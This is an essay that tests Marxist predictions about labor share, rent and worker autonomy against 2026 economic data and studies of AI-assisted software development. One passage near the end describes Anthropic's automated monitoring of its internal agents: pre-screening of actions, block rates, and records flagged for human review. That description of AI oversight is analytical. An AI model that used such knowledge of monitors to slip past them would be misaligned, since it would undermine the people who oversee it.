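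Caffentzis observes that employers routinely measure the work said to be beyond measure, by giving knowledge workers contracts with specified tasks and deadlines. An hour at a desk doesn't translate directly into value, but that isn't new either. Hand-loom weavers faced the same problem when power looms arrived.

Production also relied on knowledge well before cognitive capitalism is supposed to have begun. The economist Fritz Machlup calculated that knowledge producers already made up more than 30% of American employees in 1958. Official categories don't help much in identifying a later shift. The OECD reported that knowledge-based industries grew from 51% to 59% of value added in Germany between 1985 and 1997, but it counted finance and insurance among them. Caffentzis questions the implication that industries outside the category, such as mining and restaurants, don't depend on knowledge.

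His most interesting reply is to Vercellone's comparison with the putting-out system. Merchants were more involved in that work than the comparison suggests. They owned the materials and sometimes the tools, watched for theft, and paid by the piece, so they didn't need to supervise the work directly. The artisans did have some power. When piece rates rose, families often worked less, because they could cover their needs with fewer pieces. Employers eventually overcame this with factories and machinery, while enclosures deprived many families of the land that helped feed them.

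Caffentzis expected employers to respond similarly to knowledge workers, by finding such workers in other countries, replacing their knowledge with machines, bringing them under central control, and devising new ways to measure and pay them. His prediction, published nine years before ChatGPT, is the opposite of the autonomy prediction and much easier to check than a claim about the end of value.

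### Pitts on value as a social form

Frederick Harry Pitts criticizes the idea of value beyond measure using the New Reading of Marx, a mainly German school to which Heinrich belongs. In this reading, value is a social form. People work separately, and their different kinds of work become comparable when the products exchange for money. This applies to an hour of nursing as much as to a steel tube. The difficulty of timing a thought therefore doesn't threaten value, because nobody ever measured the value of a steel tube by timing the work that made it.

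Pitts also finds it ironic that the post-workerists Hardt and Negri need a crude version of the labor theory of value, in which value is simply hours worked, to declare the theory obsolete. His political objection is that people who believe a new society is already growing inside the old one may see no need to fight for it.

His argument shows that work being hard to time does not imply the end of value. But if selling a product is enough to make the labor in it comparable, then no data on working hours could ever show that value had broken down. Evidence can, however, settle the practical question of whether employers still measure and direct mental work.

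### Telling rent from a temporary lead

Suppose capital of 100 normally earns 10 a year, and one firm earns 40 on the same capital. If rivals adopt its methods and its earnings gradually fall to 10, the 30 above normal was extra surplus value. If the firm still earns 40 because a patent, an exclusive contract or control of a necessary input keeps capable rivals out, the 30 is rent.

A lasting high return isn't enough to show rent. A firm that releases a better product every year could earn high returns for a decade even if rivals copied each product within months. The test therefore applies to each advantage separately, and the price of last year's product is often more informative than the company's total profit. Rivals may also be slow to catch up because the work is difficult, not because they are excluded from it.

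Comparing profits with the normal return can also mislead when unsuccessful firms are left out. Suppose the normal return is 10% and four firms each invest 100 in a risky technology. If three earn nothing and the fourth earns 40, the group earns the normal return, but someone who examined only the fourth firm would find 30 of apparent rent.

A firm with an exclusive position may show no extra profit, because it has to pay a supplier whose position is stronger. The rent then appears in the supplier's accounts. It can also go to well-placed employees, and Vercellone himself writes of a "wage-rent".

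His claim is about profit in general, so a single firm can't confirm it. Suppose nine other firms of the same size earn 10 each, while the exceptional firm earns 40, of which 30 is rent. Total profit is then 130, and rent is 23% of it. For the rent prediction to hold, this percentage must rise. The test follows Caffentzis in never counting the ordinary 10 as rent, no matter how little the owners do.

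Some of the eight predictions conflict. The devaluation prediction is that a worker's skill loses value as it passes into a machine, while the autonomy prediction is that the worker's knowledge becomes more important relative to the machine. The same workers can't confirm both at once.

| Prediction | Source | Measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Marx, the Fragment | Share of working time spent directing and checking machines | Workers use the machines but do as much of the task themselves as before |
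| Devaluation | Marx, the Fragment and *Capital* | Pay and hiring for a skill before and after a machine can replace it | Pay and hiring hold up against those for skills machines can't replace |
| Falling share | Marx, *Capital* | Labor share; real wages compared with productivity | Wages keep pace with productivity |
| Breakdown | Marx, the Fragment | Sales, wages and profits as labor per product shrinks | Production for sale keeps growing while labor per product falls |
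| Rent | Vercellone | Share of total profit that exceeds the normal return and lasts through exclusion | Extra profits fade as rivals catch up |
| Autonomy | Vercellone | Who sets the tasks, methods and pace of knowledge work | Employers direct and monitor it more closely, or machines take over its skilled parts |
| Split | Vercellone | Pay, capital income and job security among people with similar education | The gaps between them stay the same or narrow |
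| Unpaid knowledge | Virno, Vercellone, Pasquinelli | Payments to the people whose knowledge went into a product, compared with what it earns | Those people receive payments that grow with the product's earnings |

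## The United States labor share from 1947 to 2026

For half a century after the Second World War, American workers' share of output fell only slightly, although productivity rose a great deal. Nonfarm businesses paid out 65.8% of their output as wages and benefits in the first quarter of 1947 and 62.8% in the last quarter of 2000, according to a table that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017. Marx's prediction of a falling labor share fits those decades poorly. Until 1973, real hourly pay grew almost as fast as productivity. After that, pay fell further behind, but until about 2000 the gap grew almost entirely because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses sold.

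The share dropped quickly after 2000. It fell below 60% in 2005 and reached 56.0% at the end of 2011, then recovered a little before falling again. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest in the series, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity was then about 22% above its 2017 average and real hourly pay about 11% above. Real pay can rise in Marx's theory of relative surplus value, as it did here, but it rose only about half as much as productivity.

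A Marxist can attribute the good decades to strong unions, since Marx's arithmetic is consistent with workers winning higher real wages. That may well be right, but then the prediction depends on bargaining power. Someone who knew only that productivity would rise could not have predicted whether the labor share would rise or fall.

### A record low and its revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a record low labor share of 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second quarter at 52.9%, and in September it changed this to 52.8%. The Commerce Department then revised the national accounts back to 2021, which raised the second quarter to about 53.4%, judging by the index in *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Because of that revision, the third-quarter figure of 53.0%,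 published on November 5, could be a new low.

Barr, a Federal Reserve official, still cited the old figure of 52.8% in a speech published a week after the revision, as EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reported. The Bureau has scheduled its own revision of the third-quarter figure for December 8, 2026.

Early estimates of pay are especially unreliable. The Bureau first estimated that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 6.3% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then cut the estimate to 3.7%, and in November 2026 raised it to 6.0%. A half-point change in the labor share in a single quarter is therefore weak evidence, but no plausible revision would erase the fall of nearly ten points since 2000.

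The Commerce Department also publishes data for a simpler, economy-wide measure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below 50%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

### The imputed pay of the self-employed

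The Bureau's measure covers nonfarm businesses, about 76% of the economy in 2025, and leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. Employees' compensation includes benefits and employers' payroll taxes. The Bureau adds pay for the self-employed by assuming they earn employees' average hourly rate.

If a shop owner works 2,000 hours a year in a sector where employees cost $40 an hour, the Bureau counts $80,000 of the owner's income as pay. If the owner makes $100,000, the Bureau counts the other $20,000 as a return on capital. If the owner later makes $160,000 while hours and employees' pay stay the same, it counts half the income as a return on capital, even if the owner earned the increase by becoming better at the work.

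DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* estimates that, across the economy, the Bureau's method assigned less than a fifth of proprietors' income to capital in 1990 and about half in 2026.

Economists can avoid the problem by looking only at corporations, but the corporate figures have a different one. Changes in the tax code encouraged owners of medical practices, consultancies and financial firms to reorganize their businesses so they could take earnings as profits instead of wages. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share to this, according to Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Their estimate can't be added to the third that Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin traced to the self-employed, because the two concern different series. Each leaves most of the decline in its series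 to be explained.

### Net income and the Tax Foundation's objection

DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, object to headlines in which capital takes nearly half of the country's income, because the part that workers don't receive includes depreciation and taxes. Removing these leaves what they call net income, which was $23.7 trillion out of $32.2 trillion in the second quarter of 2026.

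| Part of income, second quarter of 2026 | Cents per dollar of gross income | Percent of net income |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 | 68.3 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 | 22.6 |
| Income of proprietors and partners | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 | removed |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 | removed |
| Corporate income taxes | 2.8 | removed |

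On this measure, employees received about 69% in the late 1940s, about 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in 2026. DiSalvo and York conclude that labor's share has returned to roughly where it started and is within its historical range.

DiSalvo and York are right that capital doesn't take half, but their history looks different once proprietors and capital are included. Proprietors' share of net income fell from about 18% in the late 1940s to 9.1%, largely because farming declined, while capital's share rose from about 13% to 22.6%. Employees' share ended about where it began, although many people who would once have been farmers had become employees. DiSalvo and York think that proprietors' income is mostly pay for work. If all of it were, the share of net income paid for work would have fallen from about 87% to about 77%.

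Marx counted taxes as part of surplus value, so a test of his theory also depends on whether they are included in income. Adding back the 9.8 cents of taxes while still removing depreciation puts employees' share at about 60%, compared with Karabarbounis's roughly comparable figure of 63% for 2019. Employees' share of gross income fell by a similar amount over the same years, from about 53% to 50.4%, so depreciation can't explain much of the recent decline.

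### Roberts's reply

Roberts (2026), in *Labour's share*, answers the Tax Foundation from a Marxist position. He points out that 68.3% is still the lowest figure since 1948, so "all-time low" is only a slight exaggeration. He converts the Tax Foundation's shares into a rate of surplus value and finds that it has risen by 57% since 1980, 32% since the end of the Great Recession, and 17% since the end of the pandemic. The rate is now close to its peak just after the war.

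Roberts also argues that depreciation is still value that capital has taken from workers. This argument fails in Marx's own terms, because Marx counted depreciation as constant capital, not surplus value. The Tax Foundation's position on depreciation is closer to Marx's.

Roberts's comparison with the postwar peak also depends on how he counts the income of the self-employed. The Tax Foundation's figures show a peak in the late 1940s only if all proprietors' income counts as surplus value. Counted this way, the rate was about 45% (31/69) in the late 1940s, compared with 46% in 2026. But this treats a small farmer's income as if it were extracted from employees. Without proprietors' income, the rate was about 19% in the late 1940s and is about 33% now, so Roberts could have made a stronger claim.

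Recent profit growth is concentrated in a few sectors. Roberts calculates that domestic corporate profits rose by $738 billion in the year to mid-2026, with technology companies contributing $214 billion, finance $185 billion and energy $135 billion. Technology and energy account for nearly two thirds of the increase outside finance. The gains look broader over a longer period. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax profits at 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5.8% in 2000. He describes the rise as almost universal but finds large differences between industries. From 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 590% in fossil fuels, 303% in computers and electronics, and 292% in chemicals (largely drugs). Profits in food processing rose by 47.5%, slightly less than the growth of GDP in current dollars.

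### Profits that companies keep

Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, raises a different objection in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), arguing that income not paid as wages doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. From the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68%, taxes on production and imports by 87%, and rental income by 92%. Rental income includes an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Corporate profits after tax rose by 113%, but dividends and interest payments rose by only 52%. Companies kept most of the additional profit, and these retained earnings rose by 168%.

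Her point about rent and taxes is fair, and it is a reason for caution in treating the nonlabor share as profit. Her point about retained earnings is weaker. Shareholders own a company's retained earnings, which raise the value of their shares, and Marx expected capitalists to reinvest most of what they made. Her own figures imply that after-tax profits rose by 27% relative to wages. Whether companies spend those profits on research or dividends matters for growth, but they make that choice after income has been divided between workers and owners.

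### How much of the fall AI could explain

Labor's share fell about ten points after 2000, and about seven of those were lost by the end of 2011, eleven years before the release of ChatGPT. The share averaged about 54.5% in 2024, according to the Bureau's current figures. If AI had caused the entire fall since 2024, it would account for 1.5 points, or about 15% of the decline since 2000. This ceiling is rough because the older figures come from the 2017 table, and AI's true contribution could be much smaller.

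Most economists who have looked at recent years think that it is. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I don't think there's a floor'* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind high profit margins to a decade of older automation, cautious hiring and investment. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms, and he sees no reason why labor's share should stop falling at 50%.

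In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), Joel Prakken regards a falling labor share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. He reasons that because agents are close substitutes for some workers and are quickly getting cheaper, firms should add enough of this capital to raise total payments to capital relative to wages. He removed taxes on production and imports from output, because the new tariffs had lowered the official share without giving employers any more income. The adjusted share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but it did not fall between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026.

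Prakken's data stop just before two quarters in which the official share lost a full point, from about 54.0% to 53.0%. The causes of that loss can be separated with an approximate formula that Bernstein gives:

change in labor share = growth in hourly pay − inflation − productivity growth

For this series, inflation must be measured by the prices of what businesses produce. In the second quarter, at annual rates, pay rose by 4.0%, prices by 7.0% and productivity by 2.1%, so the share fell at a rate of about 5%. If prices had risen by only 2.0%, as they did in the third quarter, the share would have hardly moved. Oil prices rose sharply in the second quarter, which is also why energy companies did so well in Roberts's figures. In the third quarter, pay rose by 2.9%, prices by 2.0% and productivity by 3.6%. Productivity contributed most to that quarter's fall in the share, and AI may have contributed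 to the productivity growth. But productivity over the whole year rose by 2.1%, about the average since 1947.

Nor had AI spread far enough to transform the whole economy. In the winter of 2025-26, 18% of American firms used it, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its employees, according to census figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026). The firms that did adopt it show mixed results:

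- Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found gains in labor productivity that varied by sector.
- *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no consistent link between deeper adoption and revenue per employee among large listed companies from 2016 to 2025. Less productive firms may have been keener to adopt AI, which would hide a gain.
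- *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) looked for additional job losses among people who mainly carry out tasks, in industries that used more AI, and found none. Its measure of AI use was zero in 158 of 198 industries, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

These studies concern output and jobs. To estimate AI's effect on the labor share, researchers would need data on each firm's wages and value added before and after it adopted AI, and the same data for similar firms that didn't.

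AI could also lower the official labor share without replacing any workers. Computers in data centers age quickly, which adds to depreciation, and spending on them raises the profits of chip and cloud companies. Such a fall would be weak evidence of what happens to workers when a machine takes over their tasks.

### Rival explanations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics summarizes three partly contradictory explanations for the decline in the labor share. Karabarbounis and Neiman, using data from more than 50 countries, argue that computers and other equipment became cheaper and firms used them in place of workers. They attribute about half of the decline to this. Robert Lawrence argues almost the reverse. He says that capital and labor complement each other, and that technology made each hour of work so much more productive that capital became scarce relative to effective labor, which raised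 capital's share. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin emphasize trade. When a manufacturer imports parts that take a lot of labor to make, wages make up a smaller share of the value of the production that remains in the United States.

The growth of large firms could lower the labor share even if no firm changed how it divides its income. For example, if an industry's small firms pay out 70% of their value added in wages, its large firms pay out 40%, and each group produces half of the output, labor's share is 55%. If the large firms expand to 60% of output, the share drops to 52%. Daco's remarks about concentration fit this account, though he adds that in the 1990s the gains from cheaper software started in a few firms, spread through the economy, and later raised wages.

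Higher markups can reduce labor's share without any change in the workers or their jobs. A firm with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 might be able to raise prices because its customers have nowhere else to go. If the higher prices bring in another 10, labor's share falls from 60% to 54.5%. Where a patent or some other barrier keeps competitors out, the additional 10 is rent, so a decline caused by markups would favor Vercellone over *Capital*. The large rise in drug companies' profits makes this worth checking, but aggregate profits can't show how long each firm's advantage will last.

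Roberts puts the turning point at the end of the 1970s and attributes it to attacks on unions, privatization, and the movement of factories to low-wage countries. Bernstein also stresses bargaining power, noting that low unemployment used to raise labor's share because workers could push for higher pay, but lately the share has fallen even when unemployment was low. This is some of the better evidence for a change in power, since cheaper machines alone would not obviously remove that link. The official share fits Roberts's dating less well, because it was hardly lower in 2000 than in 1980 and most of its fall came two decades after the defeats he blames. The Tax Foundation's net measure, which he uses, fits better.

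The overall labor share can fall because the share falls within industries or because output moves toward industries that pay out less of their income in wages. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, separated these effects for wages and salaries, leaving out benefits. It found that movement between industries played about the same part after the pandemic as in earlier declines. Richard Audoly, one of the economists involved, told S&P Global (2026), "It looks like across all industries the labor share is coming down."

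So the growth of the technology sector can't be the main cause. A fall in every industry suggests a common cause, such as weaker bargaining power for workers or prices that rose faster than wages across the economy. Large firms taking a bigger share of each industry could also explain the fall, and this method doesn't separate that explanation from the others.

Karabarbounis documents declines in labor's share of income in many countries, including the United States, where the share by 2022 was at its lowest since the Great Depression. American tax law or tariffs can't explain a decline in many countries, although they may explain why the American share is as low as it is.

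### The task-based model

Mainstream economists also expect automation to lower labor's share. Their standard framework comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) describes two effects of automation in this framework. The displacement effect reduces demand for labor because machines take over tasks. The productivity effect increases demand for labor because cheaper production raises output and people get new tasks that they do better than machines.

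In a simplified example, an economy has 100 tasks, and each receives an equal part of all spending. If people perform 60 of them, labor's share is 60%. If machines take over 5 of those, it falls to 55%. Wages equal labor's share multiplied by output per worker, so they also fall unless output per worker rises by at least about 9%. If it rises by 15%, wages rise by about 5% even though labor's share has fallen. If employers then create 10 new tasks that only people can do, people perform 65 of 110 tasks, and labor's share recovers to about 59%.

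The framework leaves the effect on wages open, so researchers have to measure it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the employed proportion of the population by 0.2 percentage points, so displacement was the stronger effect where robots were common. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a more favorable result for the economy as a whole. They prove that in a competitive economy wages peak at a particular labor share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Above that level, automation raises wages while lowering labor's share. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries were above that level, and that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

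This depends heavily on competition. If a firm raises its profits by charging more, labor's share falls and workers get nothing in return. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds higher wages with a lower labor share in a model of AI. In its baseline, a 10% expansion of AI capital lowers labor's share by about 1%, or half a percentage point. But the baseline assumes that a fifth of all income already goes to AI, so the size of the effect is not a forecast for 2026.

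Since real wages can also rise in Marx's theory while labor's share falls, seeing both happen does little to favor either theory.

The task-based model and Marx's theory of relative surplus value differ on how the fall should spread. In the task-based model, labor's share falls first in the industries that automate. Relative surplus value works through the cost of living, so it should lower the share in every industry, including those where jobs haven't changed. The fall across all industries since the pandemic is closer to Marx's pattern, but one would also expect it from weaker unions or a burst of inflation, so it favors his theory only over explanations that confine the fall to automated industries.

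The theories also differ on what could reverse the fall in labor's share. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based model, new tasks for people can raise the share even if workers are no better organized, whereas in Marx's theory workers would need more bargaining power. A recovery while unions stayed weak and unemployment stayed high would therefore be evidence for the task-based model and against Marx's theory.

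## Software developers who supervise code more than they write it

Software development is a good place to see how a job changes when a machine takes over part of it, because generative AI has advanced further there than in any other occupation. The national labor share cannot show this kind of change. If Marx's supervision prediction is right, developers should be writing less code and spending more of their time directing and checking it. The breakdown prediction implies that software firms should also be losing their reasons to count labor time. Vercellone's autonomy prediction implies that developers organize the work themselves and that their knowledge matters more than the tools.

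### Anthropic's figures for its own work

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

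That article does not explain how the 90% was counted, and the figure depends on the method. Suppose an engineer spends a morning explaining a change to Claude, Claude writes 100 lines, and the engineer then rewrites 10 of them. Claude's share is 90% if we count lines and 100% if we count changes that contain any machine-written code. If we measure human working time instead, the change took the engineer a whole morning.

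Code is also a poor measure of how much Anthropic gets done. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's other headline figure, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then studied how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated its automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4,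 which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise.

Claude led under 1% of the work in February. By August, AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, and none of it had reached level 5 (full autonomy). So about a quarter of the work fitted Marx's description of the human being as "watchman and regulator", and people still helped do most of the rest. The estimate is limited because Claude models did the rating and may rate their own contribution inaccurately.

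METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic from the inside and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Globaia, a website that summarizes the assessment, reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Even a threefold speedup is far below a 45-fold increase in code.

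### A company that ordered its output doubled

The best evidence from an ordinary employer comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

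The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures how each developer's monthly output changed after they started using AI, relative to the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, the estimated gain from AI would be 25%, since 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25.

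The average developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so He and colleagues can only say that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the gain from adoption, one of them statistically insignificant. The company was close to an ideal setting, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

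By the end of the period, the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. This is strong evidence that developers had largely stopped typing code. Whether they had become supervisors depends on whether they were checking the AI's code.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. People approved about half without comment throughout.

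The percentages don't reflect how much the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 at the start, there were 310 at the end. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and never looked at 11. Of the later 310, they commented on about 65 and never looked at 99. People did more checking in total, but much more code went through unchecked.

A developer who plans a change and tests the result resembles the regulator in Marx's notes, but the median reviewer at this company, who approved twice as many changes without comment, is closer to a mere "linkage" in the system.

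The company's managers, by contrast, produced about 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, the largest increase of any group, probably because the tools let people who had written little code contribute again. There were only 42 managers, but their case shows that automation can also draw supervisors back into production.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

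Developers made 40% more commits (saved batches of changes) with autocomplete, 140% more once they also used the first kind of agent, and 180% more with all three tools. The gains were much smaller in measures closer to the finished product.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
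| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code makes up for very little missing human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is, with C for code and H for human effort:

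releases = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, releases are also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises releases by 21%. Ten times as much code raises them by 26%, and any further increase adds less than one percentage point.

Review is the most obvious such limit, and the doubled load on reviewers in the customer-support company supports that explanation. But review can't explain the largest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, which comes between lines of code and files changed, before anyone reviews a pull request. Some of that code may be longer than it needs to be. Developers may also put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss.

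Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces examined. Either the additional programs were poor or people had not yet found them. In *Capital*, labor spent on things nobody wants creates no value, so by Marx's standard a large increase in code need not be a large increase in wealth. The study leaves out programs companies write for their own use, where this problem may be smaller.

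The limit also depends on how much unchecked code an employer will accept. The customer-support company eased the limit by letting AI review and sometimes approve changes. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden loss of quality, but the reversal rate would not show whether the code had become harder to maintain.

Anthropic has automated much of its oversight as well. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. A monitoring system screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those went to people. This monitoring looks for dangerous behavior rather than checking whether a program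 works, but it still goes further than the Fragment, where the watchman's job remains human. It fits Babbage's argument better, since an employer can divide supervision into steps and mechanize them like any other work.

The weak-link model conflicts with Marx's devaluation prediction about pay. If markets paid code and human effort according to what each added, doubling the code in the example would raise the human share of income from 50% to 89%, because people would be the scarce input. Employers therefore have a reason to automate review before that happens. Rising pay for experienced reviewers would support the weak-link model, while falling pay would support Marx's prediction.

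### Hours, pay and computing costs

Marx expected employers to turn the time that machinery saves into more work, which implies that developers' hours should not have fallen. At the customer-support company, the gain of about 1.5 times would have let a developer match earlier output in fewer than 10 active days a month. Instead, active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

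These figures are based on when developers submitted or changed code, so they don't measure hours worked. A developer who submits twice as much will appear active on more days even without working longer. He et al. calculate that additional days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The evidence therefore points to a similar or slightly longer working month, with no sign of the free time Marx hoped for. Mainstream economics would predict much the same for salaried employees whose contracts haven't changed.

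Some of the added work doesn't appear in such counts. Scientific American cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who noticed engineers helping colleagues finish programs that AI had left incomplete. Some volunteer-run projects also reported that low-quality AI submissions took up their core developers' time.

The company's target, merged pull requests per engineer per month, shows that managers still used labor time as a measure. It measures output per unit of labor, much like yarn per spinner per day. The company also took on a large new cost that depends on how much computing it uses. Spending on one coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

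There is little evidence that firms have started paying developers, or billing clients, by result. Even if they had, that would not show that labor time had lost its importance. Marx argued in *Capital* that piece wages are time wages in another form. Suppose a developer earns $600 a day and normally completes two pull requests, or $300 for each. If new tools raise the normal number to four, an employer who pays by the piece can cut the rate to $150, and a day's work still costs $600. For the same reason, a software firm that charges per solved problem would still have to compare its price with what it spends on wages and computing.

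### Who sets the pace

Management set the pace at the customer-support company, at least formally, because a senior executive chose the goal, the measure and the deadline. Other employers have gone further. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its employees and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Caffentzis predicted that employers would find new ways to measure knowledge workers, and a monthly count of merged changes is one such measure.

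The evidence also partly supports Vercellone, who expected managers to set deadlines and leave the methods to workers. The company encouraged experiments and put no cap on AI use. Output barely changed when the order went out but rose as individual developers learned to use the tools, although the order had prompted many of them to start.

Vercellone's claim that workers' knowledge matters more than machinery fits the evidence less well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, but Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, and those are the decisions Vercellone thought workers were winning back from management. Expertise still had value, because users who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude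 with each instruction.

Decisions about what to do may be automated next. Anthropic tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Supervision without a breakdown

The evidence supports the supervision prediction well for writing code but less well for checking it. None of these studies measured how developers divide their working day, which would be the most direct test. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based model also predicts that people will move to the tasks machines do worse, so the change supports Marx's description but doesn't favor his theory over theirs.

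None of this supports the breakdown prediction. Heinrich's objection, that labor time can still determine value when each product takes less of it, applies to software too. The customer-support company kept selling its software while AI wrote most of the code. Anthropic disclosed its own 90% figure in a document meant to interest investors in its shares, which does not suggest that production for exchange is ending.

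## Hiring in occupations exposed to AI

Marx expected employers to pay less for a skill once a machine could replace it. The studies of software developers can't test this because they don't cover pay or the people companies decided not to hire. Payroll records, résumés and job advertisements cover both, across many occupations.

### The reserve army of labor

In *Capital*, Marx argues that machines lower pay by devaluing skills and by adding to the "industrial reserve army", the people with no work or only occasional work whom employers can draw on when business improves. Employed workers know others would gladly replace them, so they accept lower pay and longer hours. The longer hours let employers manage with fewer people, which enlarges the reserve army again. Marx thought the army's growth and shrinkage governed the general movement of wages.

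If a skill loses its value, pay should fall in the occupations that depend on it. If displaced workers then look for jobs elsewhere, they also hold down pay in occupations that have not been automated, so a study that compares the two groups of occupations will underestimate the harm.

Marx observed that factories hired many boys and discharged most of them once they grew up. In the occupations most exposed to AI, American employers have lately done nearly the opposite, keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

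### How researchers measure exposure

Most of the studies below use a measure that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team took the tasks that make up each occupation from O*NET, a US government database, and rated whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half. A task counts as 1 if the model alone is enough and as ½ if someone would first have to build software around it. If three of an occupation's ten tasks need only the model, four need extra software and three don't qualify, its exposure is (3 + 4 × ½)/10, or 50%.

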